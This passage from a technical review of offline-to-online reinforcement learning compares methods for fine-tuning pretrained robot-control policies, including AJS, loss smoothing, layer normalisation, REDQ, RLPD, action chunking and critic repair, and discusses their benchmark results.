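Near-optimal policies also seem to be more fragile. Wang and colleagues mixed each starting policy with the final policy that SAC reached from it. When the starting policy was trained on expert data, a 70:30 mixture scored below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is expert level, although both policies were good. When it was trained on data from a half-trained policy, the mixtures stayed above 0.3. This result agrees with de Lara and Shkurti's averaging test and has the same limitation.

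### Exploring from the end of the episode

Wang and colleagues propose Automatic Jump Start (AJS), which limits when the new policy may act. A guide policy controls the first $h$ steps of each episode, and an exploration policy, trained with SAC, controls the rest. At first the guide controls whole episodes. A mistake can spoil only the steps that follow it, so in an episode of 1,000 steps, a mistake at step 10 can spoil 990 steps and one at step 950 can spoil 50.

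JSRL, the method it builds on, reduces $h$ when recent returns come within a set tolerance of the previous best. Wang and colleagues found that good starting policies needed a small tolerance and mediocre ones a large tolerance, which is hard to know in advance. AJS replaces the tolerance with an estimate:

1. Before fine-tuning, FQE estimates the starting policy's value from the log.
2. After each episode, FQE estimates the value of the current combination of guide and exploration policy.
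3. If the new estimate is at least as high as the original one, $h$ decreases by a fixed amount. Otherwise it stays the same.

The fixed amount is twice the episode length divided by the planned number of episodes. For 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, $h$ can fall by 4 after each episode, so the handover takes at least half of the run. Unlike JSRL's guide, this guide keeps learning, using InAC.

Wang and colleagues tested AJS on three robots with three datasets each, using 15 runs per setting and no tuning. Relative to the starting policy, its worst returns were on average slightly lower than InAC's, while its final improvement was about as large as SAC's. JSRL variants with a tolerance of zero fell a little less but also improved less. Schedules that reduced $h$ at a preset rate all led to severe drops, so feedback from estimated performance seems to matter.

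On HalfCheetah, the handover adapted to the starting policy. The exploration policy soon controlled much of the episode when the data came from a half-trained policy, but it settled at fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps when the data came from an expert.

FQE is a bootstrapped estimate, so an overestimate could start the handover too early. Some of the error may cancel because the comparison uses two outputs of the same network. All nine settings are locomotion tasks with frequent rewards, and FQE may be less reliable when the only reward comes at the end of an episode.

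### Changing the loss gradually

An agent can also keep its offline constraint at first and phase it out. A 2022 variant of TD3+BC, *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), already relaxed the constraint with stable fine-tuning in mind. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* proposes a general form, which mixes the offline and online losses for both the actor and the critic:

$$L_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,L_{\text{offline}} + \alpha_t\,L_{\text{online}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \min(t/h,\,1).$$

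Here $h$ is the length of the transition in environment steps. With $h = 50{,}000$, the two losses have equal weight at step 25,000, and the offline loss has zero weight from step 50,000 onward. Each update draws one batch from the log for the offline loss and one from new experience for the online loss.

On locomotion tasks, the offline loss is TD3+BC's and the online loss is TD3's. The two actor losses can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so the method also adjusts their scale gradually, by equal ratios, so that a scale going from 0.01 to 1 is 0.1 halfway through. On AntMaze and Adroit, both losses come from SPOT, an offline method that penalises actions outside the range of the log. On these tasks, the transition mainly replaces logged data with new data, and the policy remains constrained.

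The researchers did five runs on each of 14 D4RL tasks, with a million offline updates followed by 500,000 steps of interaction. The scores are from the end of fine-tuning. OPT is Shin and colleagues' method, used here without its balanced replay.

| Method | Locomotion (6) | AntMaze (4) | Adroit (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no fine-tuning | 35 | 35 | 13 |
| Interaction only, from scratch | 53 | 0 | 65 |
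| Abrupt switch | 70 | 46 | 58 |
| AWAC | 46 | 5 | 14 |
| Cal-QL | 42 | 44 | 61 |
| OPT | 52 | 69 | 77 |
| Loss smoothing | 74 | 83 | 76 |

Overall, loss smoothing scored 77.6, against 65.9 for OPT, 58.2 for the abrupt switch, 48.8 for Cal-QL and 21.7 for AWAC. Its advantage over the abrupt switch is uneven. The whole locomotion gain comes from Hopper with random logs, where scores vary widely between runs. Most of the Adroit gain comes from the door task, where the score rose from 0.3 to 63. The AntMaze gain is larger and more consistent.

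Several features of the test favour the new method. The researchers chose $h$ separately for each suite from results on the same tasks. On locomotion, the abrupt switch also trained without the log, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a gradual transition from that of continued access to logged data. The researchers did separate these effects when adapting an image classifier, and smoothing beat a constant mixture of the same duration by at most 0.25 percentage points. The baselines may also be weak, since Cal-QL scored only 13 on HalfCheetah with random logs, well below its scores in the two earlier studies.

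### When a constraint is worth keeping

The locomotion results allow a direct comparison of good and poor data. These are averages over the same three robots, with logs from half-trained and from random policies:

| Method | Half-trained logs | Random logs |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC policy before fine-tuning | 59 | 10 |
| AWAC, constrained throughout | 74 | 18 |
| Loss smoothing, constraint phased out | 84 | 64 |
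| Abrupt switch to TD3 | 83 | 58 |
| TD3 from scratch | 54 | 53 |

The constrained agent ended 20 points above the one that started from scratch when the logs came from a half-trained policy, but 35 points below it when the logs were random. AWAC differs from TD3 in other ways too, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap, but it makes sense that a constraint would help less with random logs. Imitating the better actions in a random log still yields poor behaviour, and a policy that scores 10 can't get much worse. Random logs also cover more actions, so there is less need to guard against the critic's errors on unfamiliar ones.

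When the data are good but narrow, the starting policy is valuable and the critic has been trained on few other actions. Wang and colleagues' results with expert data support a strict constraint here, at least until the agent has tried enough actions near its usual path.

Sparse rewards complicate this rule. AntMaze logs cover much of the maze but rarely contain a complete successful route, so they are broad and mediocre. Yet the best transition there took 250,000 steps, five times as many as on locomotion and Adroit. An agent trained from scratch never reached the goal, which suggests that the agent needed the pretrained policy to find any reward.

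All of these constraints become less useful as the agent collects live data. At the first update, the agent has almost no evidence about its new actions, and the constraint makes up for that lack. After a few hundred thousand steps, the buffer contains the results of many of those actions, and the same constraint mostly keeps the policy near behaviour it could improve on. Li and colleagues' averages are consistent with this. Where the policy was better than its dataset, keeping the pretraining restrictions reduced both the early drop in performance and the later gain.

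It is less clear whether the constraint should relax on a fixed schedule or in response to performance. Preset schedules failed in Wang and colleagues' tests, which took the worst return into account, but loss smoothing uses a preset schedule and achieved good final scores. These results are hard to compare because neither study tests the other's method, and a good final score can follow a deep early drop in return.

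## Making value estimates less prone to error

Instead of constraining the policy, an engineer can change the critic: its network, the way it computes targets, or how often it trains.

### Layer normalisation

Most critics are neural networks made of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns that sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. Far from the training data, such a network behaves like a linear function, so its output can keep growing as the input moves further away. If it does, an actor that searches for high values will move towards extreme actions.

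*Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a layer's sums from each sum and divides the result by their standard deviation, before the cutoff at zero. If a layer has two units with sums of 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised sums are 1 and −1. A more distant input might produce sums of 30 and 10, which also normalise to 1 and −1. With final weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the ordinary network's output rises from 1.7 to 17, while the normalised network outputs 0.5 for both inputs.

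Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, turn this into a bound on the Q-value. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the normalised sums in the last hidden layer, $d$ the number of units in that layer, and $w$ the final weights. Then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \text{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\text{relu}(\psi(s,a))\| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \sqrt{d}\,\|w\|.$$

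The first inequality holds because a weighted sum cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Relu replaces negative entries with 0, which cannot lengthen a vector. The squares of $d$ normalised numbers average 1, so the vector's length is $\sqrt d$. Ball and colleagues leave out this factor, which is 16 for their layers of 256 units.

The bound applies to every action in every state, however unfamiliar, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. If $\|w\|$ is 1, the critic can still output values up to 16 in a task whose returns lie between 0 and 1. In the corridor, it could assign a value of 2 to the worthless action $b$. Training can also raise the bound by increasing the weights.

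Ball and colleagues illustrate the effect by fitting small networks to points inside a circle, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's output grew without limit, while the normalised network's output stayed bounded. The true distance also keeps growing outside the circle, so the example shows that normalisation limits extrapolation, not that it makes extrapolation more accurate.

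### How an update reaches distant actions

Layer normalisation also changes how much an update for one action affects the values of others. Values can diverge if raising a logged estimate by 1 raises the estimate in its target by slightly more than 1. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues call this *self-excitation* and examine why networks are prone to it.

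In one calculation, updating a two-layer network at the input (0.1, 0.2) changed its output at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as at the updated point. If the policy's next action lay at that distant point, raising a logged estimate by 0.1 would raise its target by about 0.45, widening the gap between them. With layer normalisation, the change was largest at the updated point and faded with distance.

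In practice, when values diverge, the policy tends to move to the most extreme actions allowed. An ordinary critic's output changes most for those actions, so each update raises the target further.

For a whole dataset, the analysis uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares these effects across all transitions. If the eigenvalue is positive, training diverges. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues extrapolated the growth of the estimates between steps 450 and 500 and predicted that training would break down at step 605, which it did. The theory assumes fixed data and no slowly changing target network, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning.

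On one dataset for the simulated walker, layer normalisation kept the eigenvalue low and the Q-values stable without any constraint on the policy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not prevent divergence. Neither did dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With a random 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, it raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from about 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full datasets.

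Yue and colleagues also tested agents that learned by interaction on Hopper and the walker. SAC without a target network stayed near zero, but adding layer normalisation made it perform as well as ordinary SAC. Layer normalisation therefore seems to help beyond fixed datasets, although the theory covers only those.

### The lower of two random critics

Layer normalisation does little about moderate overestimates, which arise whenever a target uses the highest of several noisy values. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, reduce these with an ensemble. Their method, REDQ, trains ten critics. For each update, it draws a random set $\mathcal M$ of two critics and uses the lower estimate. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the target is

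$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i\in\mathcal M} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a').$$

All ten critics train towards this target, and the actor learns to score well under their average.

Consider again the state with ten equally good actions, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the target takes the minimum over $M$ critics with independent errors, then uses the highest resulting value:

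| Critics in the minimum | Average error in the highest value |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +0.07 |
| 3 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.07 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with independent errors, the average error depends on $M$, the number of critics over which the minimum is taken, but not on the size of the ensemble. A larger ensemble makes the average of the critics less noisy. An engineer can therefore use ten critics for stability without taking the minimum of all ten, which would make the targets too pessimistic.

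It is optimistic to assume that the critics' errors are independent, because the critics share the same data and targets. In Kumar and colleagues' offline tests on Hopper, even the lowest of 20 ordinary estimates was far too high.

### More updates for each step

Extra updates let an agent learn more from each transition, which helps when interaction is limited. REDQ makes 20 updates per environment step, compared with one for standard SAC. If each update removed 10% of an error, 90% of the error would remain after one update and about 12% after 20.

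The same increase can make other errors worse. In the earlier two-state example with a single shared weight and $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 0.1 makes the erroneous weight grow by 8% per update, so 20 updates multiply it by 4.7. All 20 happen before the next transition arrives, so the agent has no new evidence that could correct the error.

Chen and colleagues found that SAC with 20 updates per step performed poorly on the two hardest of their four simulated robots. The average error in its value estimates fluctuated during training, and the errors varied widely between state-action pairs. REDQ's estimates were slightly too low, but by a similar amount across pairs, which matters less because it mostly preserves the ranking of actions. An agent that averaged its critics without taking a minimum did better than SAC but worse than REDQ.

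*Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that ensembles make these updates computationally intensive. Layer normalisation is a safeguard that needs less computation. *SERL* (2024), which introduces a robot-learning system of the same name, states that layer normalisation allows higher update-to-data ratios.

### RLPD: no pretraining, but a carefully trained critic

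RLPD, which Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines all three techniques with logged data:

1. The agent starts with a random actor and ten random critics, all of which use layer normalisation.
2. After each environment step, it makes 20 updates. Each batch contains 128 logged transitions and 128 new ones.
3. Depending on the task, each target uses one randomly chosen critic or the lower of two.

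This comes to 200 critic updates per environment step, compared with two for an agent that updates each of two critics once. Ball and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, but that can be true only compared with online methods that already train this intensively.

On 21 tasks from AntMaze, Adroit and D4RL locomotion, RLPD matched or beat the strongest earlier method for each suite. It was the first to solve all six AntMaze tasks reliably, and it used less than a third of the interaction that earlier methods were allowed. On the Adroit door task, it scored 2.5 times the previous best. Pretrained agents performed better at the start, but RLPD typically caught up after about 10,000 steps.

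When Ball and colleagues then removed or replaced individual parts of RLPD, they found that layer normalisation mattered most with little data. With only 22 expert demonstrations in the Adroit logs instead of 500 trajectories, RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without normalisation it made no progress on any task. With the full logs, normalisation made results more consistent on two of the three tasks but slightly lowered the average on the ball-moving task. Its effect on locomotion was mixed.

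The ensemble generally worked better than weight decay or dropout. Dropout did well on a walker task but not on tasks with sparse rewards. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates hurt performance in a large maze and on a humanoid controlled from camera images, so even this mild pessimism can be too strong. Changing the share of logged data in each batch did not affect results much, although half was the best compromise overall.

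RLPD was still a strong baseline in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) compared it with pretrained agents on 25 OGBench robot-arm tasks. After a million steps of interaction, RLPD succeeded 67% of the time, more than any pretrained method that chose one action at a time. The best methods, which chose several actions at once, reached 86%. On the hardest tasks, which involve four cubes, RLPD never succeeded, while the two leading methods succeeded 73% and 77% of the time.

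In other comparisons, RLPD did better on some tasks and worse on others. It beat WSRL on Adroit's ball-moving task but lost to it in a large maze. WSRL uses much of RLPD's design, though Zhou and colleagues apply layer normalisation to the actor as well as the critics. Shin and colleagues added a million pretraining updates to RLPD and built their own method on top of it.

By 2026, newer studies had begun using other baselines. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* discusses RLPD as earlier work, but tests its idea of a fresh critic mainly on methods that choose several actions at once.

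### Noise in the target's action

A critic may overestimate one precise action while valuing its neighbours correctly. The actor can find this narrow peak, and bootstrapping then passes the peak value backwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, flatten such peaks by adding random noise $\epsilon$ to the action in the target:

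$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a'+\epsilon).$$

The noise added to the policy's action has a standard deviation of 0.3 and never exceeds 0.6 in either direction. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 2 to motion commands within 0.1 of the policy's choice and 0.5 to all others. The noisy action falls within that range about 26% of the time, so the average value in the target is 0.89 instead of 2. TD3 uses the same technique. The technique has a drawback in tasks that require precision, because it also lowers the estimated value of a good action when the actions near it really are bad.

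The method, called SO2, adds this noise to SAC with an ensemble and makes ten updates per step. It trains on both the log and new experience.

The motivation came from measuring pretrained critics' value estimates on new data from their own policies. Compared with SAC agents of similar performance, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated values, while EDAC, an ensemble method, underestimated them. All three also ranked state-action pairs less accurately than SAC did. Nakamoto and colleagues had found CQL's values too low, but they used logged state-action pairs in a different task, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

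On 12 locomotion datasets, SO2 reached an average score of 99 after 100,000 steps, compared with 76 for Lee and colleagues' pessimistic ensemble with balanced replay. The comparison favours SO2 because it started fine-tuning at 76, while the other method started at 48. Lee and colleagues' method gained more (28 points, compared with 23 for SO2), but it also had more room to improve.

Tests on four walker datasets give better evidence for the two changes. SO2 averaged 95 with both changes, 77 without the noise, and 81 with only one update per step. At least half of each benefit came from the random dataset, where the policy has the most to learn. The amount of noise also mattered. On the random dataset, noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 was no better than no noise. These figures are averages of only four runs.

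### Bootstrapping less often

Instead of making each estimate more reliable, an agent can use fewer estimates. An *$n$-step target* adds up the recorded rewards from $n$ consecutive steps before it bootstraps:

$$y = R_n + \gamma^n\, Q(s_{t+n}, a'),$$

where $R_n$ is the sum of those $n$ rewards, discounted as in the return, and $s_{t+n}$ is the state the agent reaches $n$ steps after step $t$.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and has a single reward at the end. With one-step targets, the first state's value depends on a chain of 99 bootstraps, because every target except the last contains an estimate. Five-step targets reduce the chain to 19. The table is based on an assumed error of about 0.01 per bootstrap, without discounting.

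| Steps per target | Bootstraps over 100 steps | Total error if all have the same sign | Typical total if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five-step targets carry information about the final reward back five steps at a time, so value estimates are corrected faster than with one-step targets. They also limit how much errors accumulate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error per target can grow by a factor of at most about 20, compared with 100 for one-step targets.

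But the recorded steps may come from an older policy, which introduces *off-policy bias*. In the corridor, suppose the current policy always takes $a$, while one logged episode in five ends with the worthless action $b$. The correct value of $a$ in the first state is 0.81. A three-step target is 0.81 for four episodes and 0 for the fifth, so the estimate settles at 0.65. This estimate reflects the old policy's behaviour after the first step, and more training on the same data won't correct it. A one-step target avoids this bias because it uses the current policy's next action, but it depends on the critic's estimate for that action.

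The bias usually makes values too low when the new policy is better than the old one. It affects estimates learned from the agent's own earlier experience as well as from the log. In principle, an engineer could reweight each sequence by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that collected it, but these weights can become enormous. Li, Park and Levine (2025) note in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that practical methods therefore cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

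### Valuing several actions at once

*Action chunking* avoids the misattribution by treating a short sequence of actions as a single choice. The critic estimates $Q(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1})$, the value of taking these $h$ actions and then following the policy. Its target adds the rewards from exactly those actions before bootstrapping from the next chunk. In the corridor, the chunk $(a,a,a)$ has a value of 0.81 and $(a,a,b)$ has a value of 0, so a bad final action no longer lowers the estimate for a good first one.

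*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* calls this approach Q-chunking and usually uses chunks of five actions. The policy imitates logged action sequences. In the simplest version, the agent samples several chunks from the policy and carries out the one with the highest estimated value. The study compared one-step, multi-step and chunked versions of three methods on the same 25 tasks. The figures are percentage success rates after fine-tuning.

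| Base method | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | Action chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several sampled actions | 63 | 50 | 86 |
| FQL | 58 | 57 | 86 |
| IFQL | 47 | 44 | 59 |

FQL and IFQL are offline methods whose policies, like diffusion policies, turn noise into actions. Chunks improved all three methods, but multi-step targets did not improve the average for any of them, which suggests that the targets' bias outweighed the benefit of fewer bootstraps.

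Better value estimates may explain only part of this gain, because chunks also change exploration. Early in training, the chunked agent paused less and moved the arm through a wider range of positions. Chunks also need a suitable policy. RLPD's success rate fell from 67% to 61% when it used chunks without having to imitate logged sequences.

Longer chunks reduce bootstrapping further but are harder to learn, and the agent can't react to new observations until it has finished the current chunk. On tasks with three cubes, performance improved as chunks grew to 10 actions. Chunks of 25 sped up early learning but led to worse final results, and agents with chunks of 50 never succeeded. Agents that made five updates per step learned no faster than those that made one.

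*Decoupled Q-Chunking* identifies a subtler bias, which arises in chunked targets when the later actions in a logged chunk depended on what happened along the way. Suppose a grasp holds half the time, and the operators lift only after a successful grasp. Every logged chunk of "grasp, then lift" succeeds, so the critic values it at 1, even though an agent that commits to both actions in advance succeeds only half the time.

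The paper proves that the learned policy is close to optimal if the log covers the necessary chunks and if replaying any logged chunk, without responding to the states reached along the way, leads to nearly the same distribution of states as in the log. If the distributions match only on average over chunks, the agent may prefer a chunk that succeeded through luck. The paper also proves that chunks are better than $n$-step targets when the bias from poor logged actions is large compared with the mismatch between replayed and logged states.

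The proposed remedy trains the critic on long chunks and the policy on shorter ones, so the agent can react sooner. It outperformed earlier methods on the six hardest OGBench environments in that study, but was tested only in offline learning. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same trade-off between slow one-step targets and biased multi-step ones.

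### Fitting complete returns

A critic can avoid bootstrapping altogether by learning to predict the return of each complete episode. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does this for a large robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. Its value function takes camera images and a language instruction and predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a penalty for failure. The training target for each recorded moment is the return the robot or its operator actually obtained from then on.

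The robot practises a task, sometimes with human corrections, and the researchers retrain the value function on all the data collected. They then use it to label each action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on all the actions, with this label as an extra input, so it can produce better-than-expected actions when the robot runs. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Practice, human corrections and policy training all contributed, so these gains don't isolate the effect of avoiding bootstrapping.

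Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is "less optimal" than an off-policy Q-function, but they found it simple and highly reliable. It estimates the value of the mixture of demonstrations and earlier policies that produced the data, not the value of the policy being trained. Each round of practice adds data that make this mixture more relevant, but the value function still lags behind an improving policy.

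Complete returns also don't guarantee stable learning, as the collapses in Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari experiments showed.

They are least suitable when no logged episode contains a complete solution. In AntMaze, a walk that stops halfway to the goal has a return of 0, even if it follows the best route up to that point. Another walk may start near where the first one stopped and reach the goal. Bootstrapping can connect the two, because the target at the end of the first walk can use a value learned from the second.

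## Whether to keep, repair or replace the pretrained value function

Most of the methods described so far start fine-tuning with a pretrained actor and critic, while RLPD starts with neither. An engineer can also keep the actor but repair the critic or train a new one. This choice matters because many robot policies learn by imitation alone and come without a critic. Dong and colleagues note that using offline reinforcement learning to retrain such a policy jointly with a critic can be difficult and costly.

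A pretrained critic may contain information that the policy lacks, such as which mistakes greatly reduce return or how far each part of a maze is from the goal. A new critic starts with arbitrary values, and an actor that learns from them can quickly get worse. However, replacing the critic also removes the errors that the old one built up during pretraining.

### A critic that harms its own policy

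Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the critic's part in the early performance drop. They pretrained agents on Hopper logs from a half-trained policy, then froze the critic and trained only the actor, using states from a random policy's logs. The agent collected no data, and because the critic was frozen, bootstrapping could not spread new errors.

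Performance still fell below its pretrained level, whether the critic came from CQL or from SAC plus an imitation term, and it fell even further with AWAC. The critics' existing rankings of actions in unfamiliar states were enough to damage the policy. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because a half-trained agent would not normally meet so many of a random policy's states at once.

### Rebuilding the values from the policy

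Yu and Zhang's remedy uses a property of SAC. For a given Q-function, SAC's ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus for randomness. Solving for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = Z(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

Yu and Zhang discard the pretrained Q-function and replace it with $\log \pi_0(a\mid s) + Z(s)$, where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy. The entropy temperature $\alpha$ starts at 1. They train $Z$ to make the TD errors on the logged data small. $Z(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect the choice between them.

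Suppose the policy grips the can from above 90% of the time and from the side 10% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, so the new critic gives the grip from above a value 2.2 higher than the grip from the side. With that gap, SAC's ideal policy is again 90% and 10%, so the first actor update should leave the policy unchanged. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a value 9.1 below that of the grip from above, so the actor is unlikely to drift towards it.

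The drawback is that the gaps between values now reflect only how often the policy takes each action. The gap is 2.2 whether gripping from the side wastes a second or drops the can, so the agent has to relearn such differences from rewards.

During fine-tuning, the critic is $\log \pi_0(a\mid s) + R(s,a)$. The network $R$ starts equal to $Z$ and then learns to distinguish between actions, while the fixed first term still discourages departures from the pretrained policy. To test whether this discouragement alone explained the result, Yu and Zhang combined it with the original pretrained critic in two ways. Performance on Hopper dropped clearly both times, so replacing the old values also mattered.

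On 15 locomotion datasets, the aligned agents averaged 83 after 100,000 steps of interaction, and agents that used CQL with balanced replay averaged 82. The aligned agents gained 19 points and the CQL agents 13, but the aligned agents had started 4 points lower. Without alignment, the same pretrained agents lost 5 points on average. On nine of the datasets, the aligned agents averaged 93.9 when fine-tuning included the logged data and 93.5 when it didn't.

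Later tests by Shin and colleagues were less favourable. Aligned agents scored about 95 in two small mazes but 0 in four larger ones. The pretrained policies for the larger mazes may have been too weak to be worth preserving, in which case a critic that encourages the same behaviour would not help.

### Re-evaluating the policy, then aligning the critic

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, try to keep more of the value information. They distinguish two ways in which a pretrained critic can be unsuitable:

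- An *evaluation mismatch* means that pretraining and fine-tuning estimate values differently. CQL's values, for example, jump when the pessimistic penalty disappears.
- An *improvement mismatch* means that the actor did not learn from the critic's scores alone. TD3+BC's actor also imitates the log, so its usual action may not be the one that the critic ranks highest.

IQL has both problems. Its critic does not evaluate the policy that the agent uses, and its actor learns by weighted imitation.

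To remove the evaluation mismatch, Luo and colleagues used FQE to train a new critic, without pessimism, for the fixed pretrained policy. When they trained an actor with this critic, performance fell sharply and did not recover, whether the critic stayed fixed or kept learning. Lee and colleagues' agent with an FQE critic had also lost its good starting policy, so removing pessimism alone is not enough.

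The theory they cite helps explain why. It bounds the error of the re-evaluated values, assuming the log covers the pretrained policy's own states and actions well. But an actor update compares those actions with others, which the log may cover poorly.

Their second step corrects the ranking. They keep the value of the policy's preferred action $\dot a$ and put a cap on all the others:

$$Q'(s,a) = \min\Big(Q(s,\dot a) - \alpha\big[\log\pi_0(\dot a\mid s) - \log\pi_0(a\mid s)\big],\; Q(s,a)\Big).$$

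Suppose the grip from above has a value of 0.8 and a probability of 90%, the side grip has a probability of 10%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The cap for the side grip is then 0.8 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.58. If the re-evaluated critic gives the side grip a value of 1.5, alignment lowers it to 0.58, but a value of 0.3 stays unchanged. Unlike Yu and Zhang's method, this one preserves the scale of the values and any estimates below the cap.

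TD3's policy outputs a single action rather than probabilities, so the TD3 version lowers the cap as the distance from that action increases. A third version is for PPO, an on-policy method. All three also penalise departures from a reference policy, which changes whenever the agent finds a better one.

In a small maze with varied logs, IQL's score fell from 57 to 36 over 200,000 steps, while Cal-QL's rose from 24 to 71. The three new versions reached 52 with TD3, 80 with SAC and 86 with PPO. On locomotion tasks, the new versions generally learned faster and more steadily than earlier methods, although Lee and colleagues' ensemble sometimes finished higher after a severe early drop. The penalty on policy changes contributes to this stability, so the results do not isolate the effect of repairing the critic.

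Both repairs depend on a reliable pretrained policy. In Adroit's ball-moving task, where pretrained policies rarely succeed, alignment would give the highest values to actions that usually fail.

### Training the critic to fit the next stage

An engineer can also change pretraining so that the critic needs no repair. SMAC, by de Lara and Shkurti, starts from the same property of SAC but uses slopes instead of values. If $Q$ equals $Z + \alpha\log\pi$, then a small change in the action must change $Q$ and $\alpha\log\pi$ by the same amount. SMAC therefore trains the critic so that its slope,

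$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) \approx \alpha(s)\,\nabla_a \log \pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s),$$

points towards actions that are common in successful logged episodes. A diffusion model trained on the log estimates the right-hand slope. Half of the actions in this part of the loss come from the current policy and half are random, so values also slope back towards the data from far away.

After pretraining with SMAC, performance did not drop initially on any of six D4RL tasks when training switched to SAC, so the pretrained critic was good enough to keep. On four of the tasks, regret was 34–58% lower than with the best alternative. The shape of the values may not explain all of this improvement, because SMAC also uses a different optimiser during pretraining and its policy differs from those of the other methods.

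### Adding a second critic

Online Pre-Training (OPT), by Shin and colleagues, keeps the old critic and adds a new one:

1. The pretrained policy acts for 25,000 steps without learning.
2. A new critic trains for 50,000 updates on both the log and this new data. The policy and the old critic stay fixed.
3. In fine-tuning, both critics continue to learn, and the actor is trained to score well under $(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}$.

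The weight $\kappa$ usually rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so control passes gradually to the new critic. The second stage uses an unusual loss:

$$L(\psi) = L_{\text{log}}(\psi) + L_{\text{new}}\big(\psi - \eta\nabla L_{\text{log}}(\psi)\big).$$

The last term is the TD error on new data *after* a trial update on logged data with step size $\eta$. Training therefore favours parameters from which an update on logged data also improves the fit to new data.

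In two large mazes, OPT's performance depended on how the second critic was trained before fine-tuning. OPT averaged 84, but the average fell to 27 when the second critic had trained only on the new data, 17 when it started fine-tuning with random values, and 8 when it had trained on a plain sum of the two losses.

The following table shows scores after 300,000 steps of interaction. The middle columns average the scores over the three simulated robots, and the last column sums the scores for all nine datasets.

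| Method | Random logs | Half-trained policy | Replay data from training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT with TD3 | 96 | 108 | 109 | 939.1 |
| Lee and colleagues' ensemble | 72 | 108 | 107 | 860.9 |
| TD3 | 60 | 95 | 95 | 752.4 |
| Actor-critic alignment | 71 | 88 | 87 | 738.5 |
| Cal-QL | 18 | 89 | 88 | 586.8 |

About 70 points of OPT's 78-point lead over Lee and colleagues' ensemble come from the random logs. On those datasets, Shin and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1 from the start because they considered the old critic too biased, so the actor never used it. The lead is therefore mostly evidence for replacing a critic that learned from poor data. A version of OPT that gave the old critic the same extra training, without adding a new one, scored 9 on the walker with random logs, compared with 88 for full OPT. On the other eight datasets, the difference between the two versions averaged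 only 4 points.

The mazes provide better evidence for blending:

| Critic that the actor uses | Four small and medium mazes | Two large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | 91 | 49 |
| New only | 96 | 45 |
| Equal blend | 97 | 67 |
| Gradual change from old to new | 98 | 84 |

Either critic alone performed much worse than the blend in the large mazes. The blend may have done better because the old critic contains useful information about routes, but averaging any two critics also makes their estimates less noisy. Testing a blend of two new critics would help separate these explanations, but Shin and colleagues do not report one. The large-maze results also vary widely between the five runs.

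OPT increased training time by about half, from 4,000 to 6,000 seconds on one task. It uses less compute than some competing methods because it needs no large ensemble.

### Keeping only the policy

Dong and colleagues found that a pretrained critic brought little or no benefit across six tasks. On some tasks, it sped up learning slightly at first, but the advantage disappeared as fine-tuning continued. All agents used EXPO, which stays close to the base policy's actions, so even a poor critic could not move the agents far at once.

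Their explanation is that pretraining estimates the wrong quantity. Suppose a slow grip is worth 0.8 under the pretrained policy and a fast grip only 0.5, because the fast grip leaves the can tilted and the policy often drops tilted cans. A better policy could steady the can and deliver it sooner, making the fast grip worth 0.9 and the slow one 0.85. Even a perfectly accurate critic for the pretrained policy would then rank the slow grip higher, although the fast grip is better under the policy that fine-tuning should produce.

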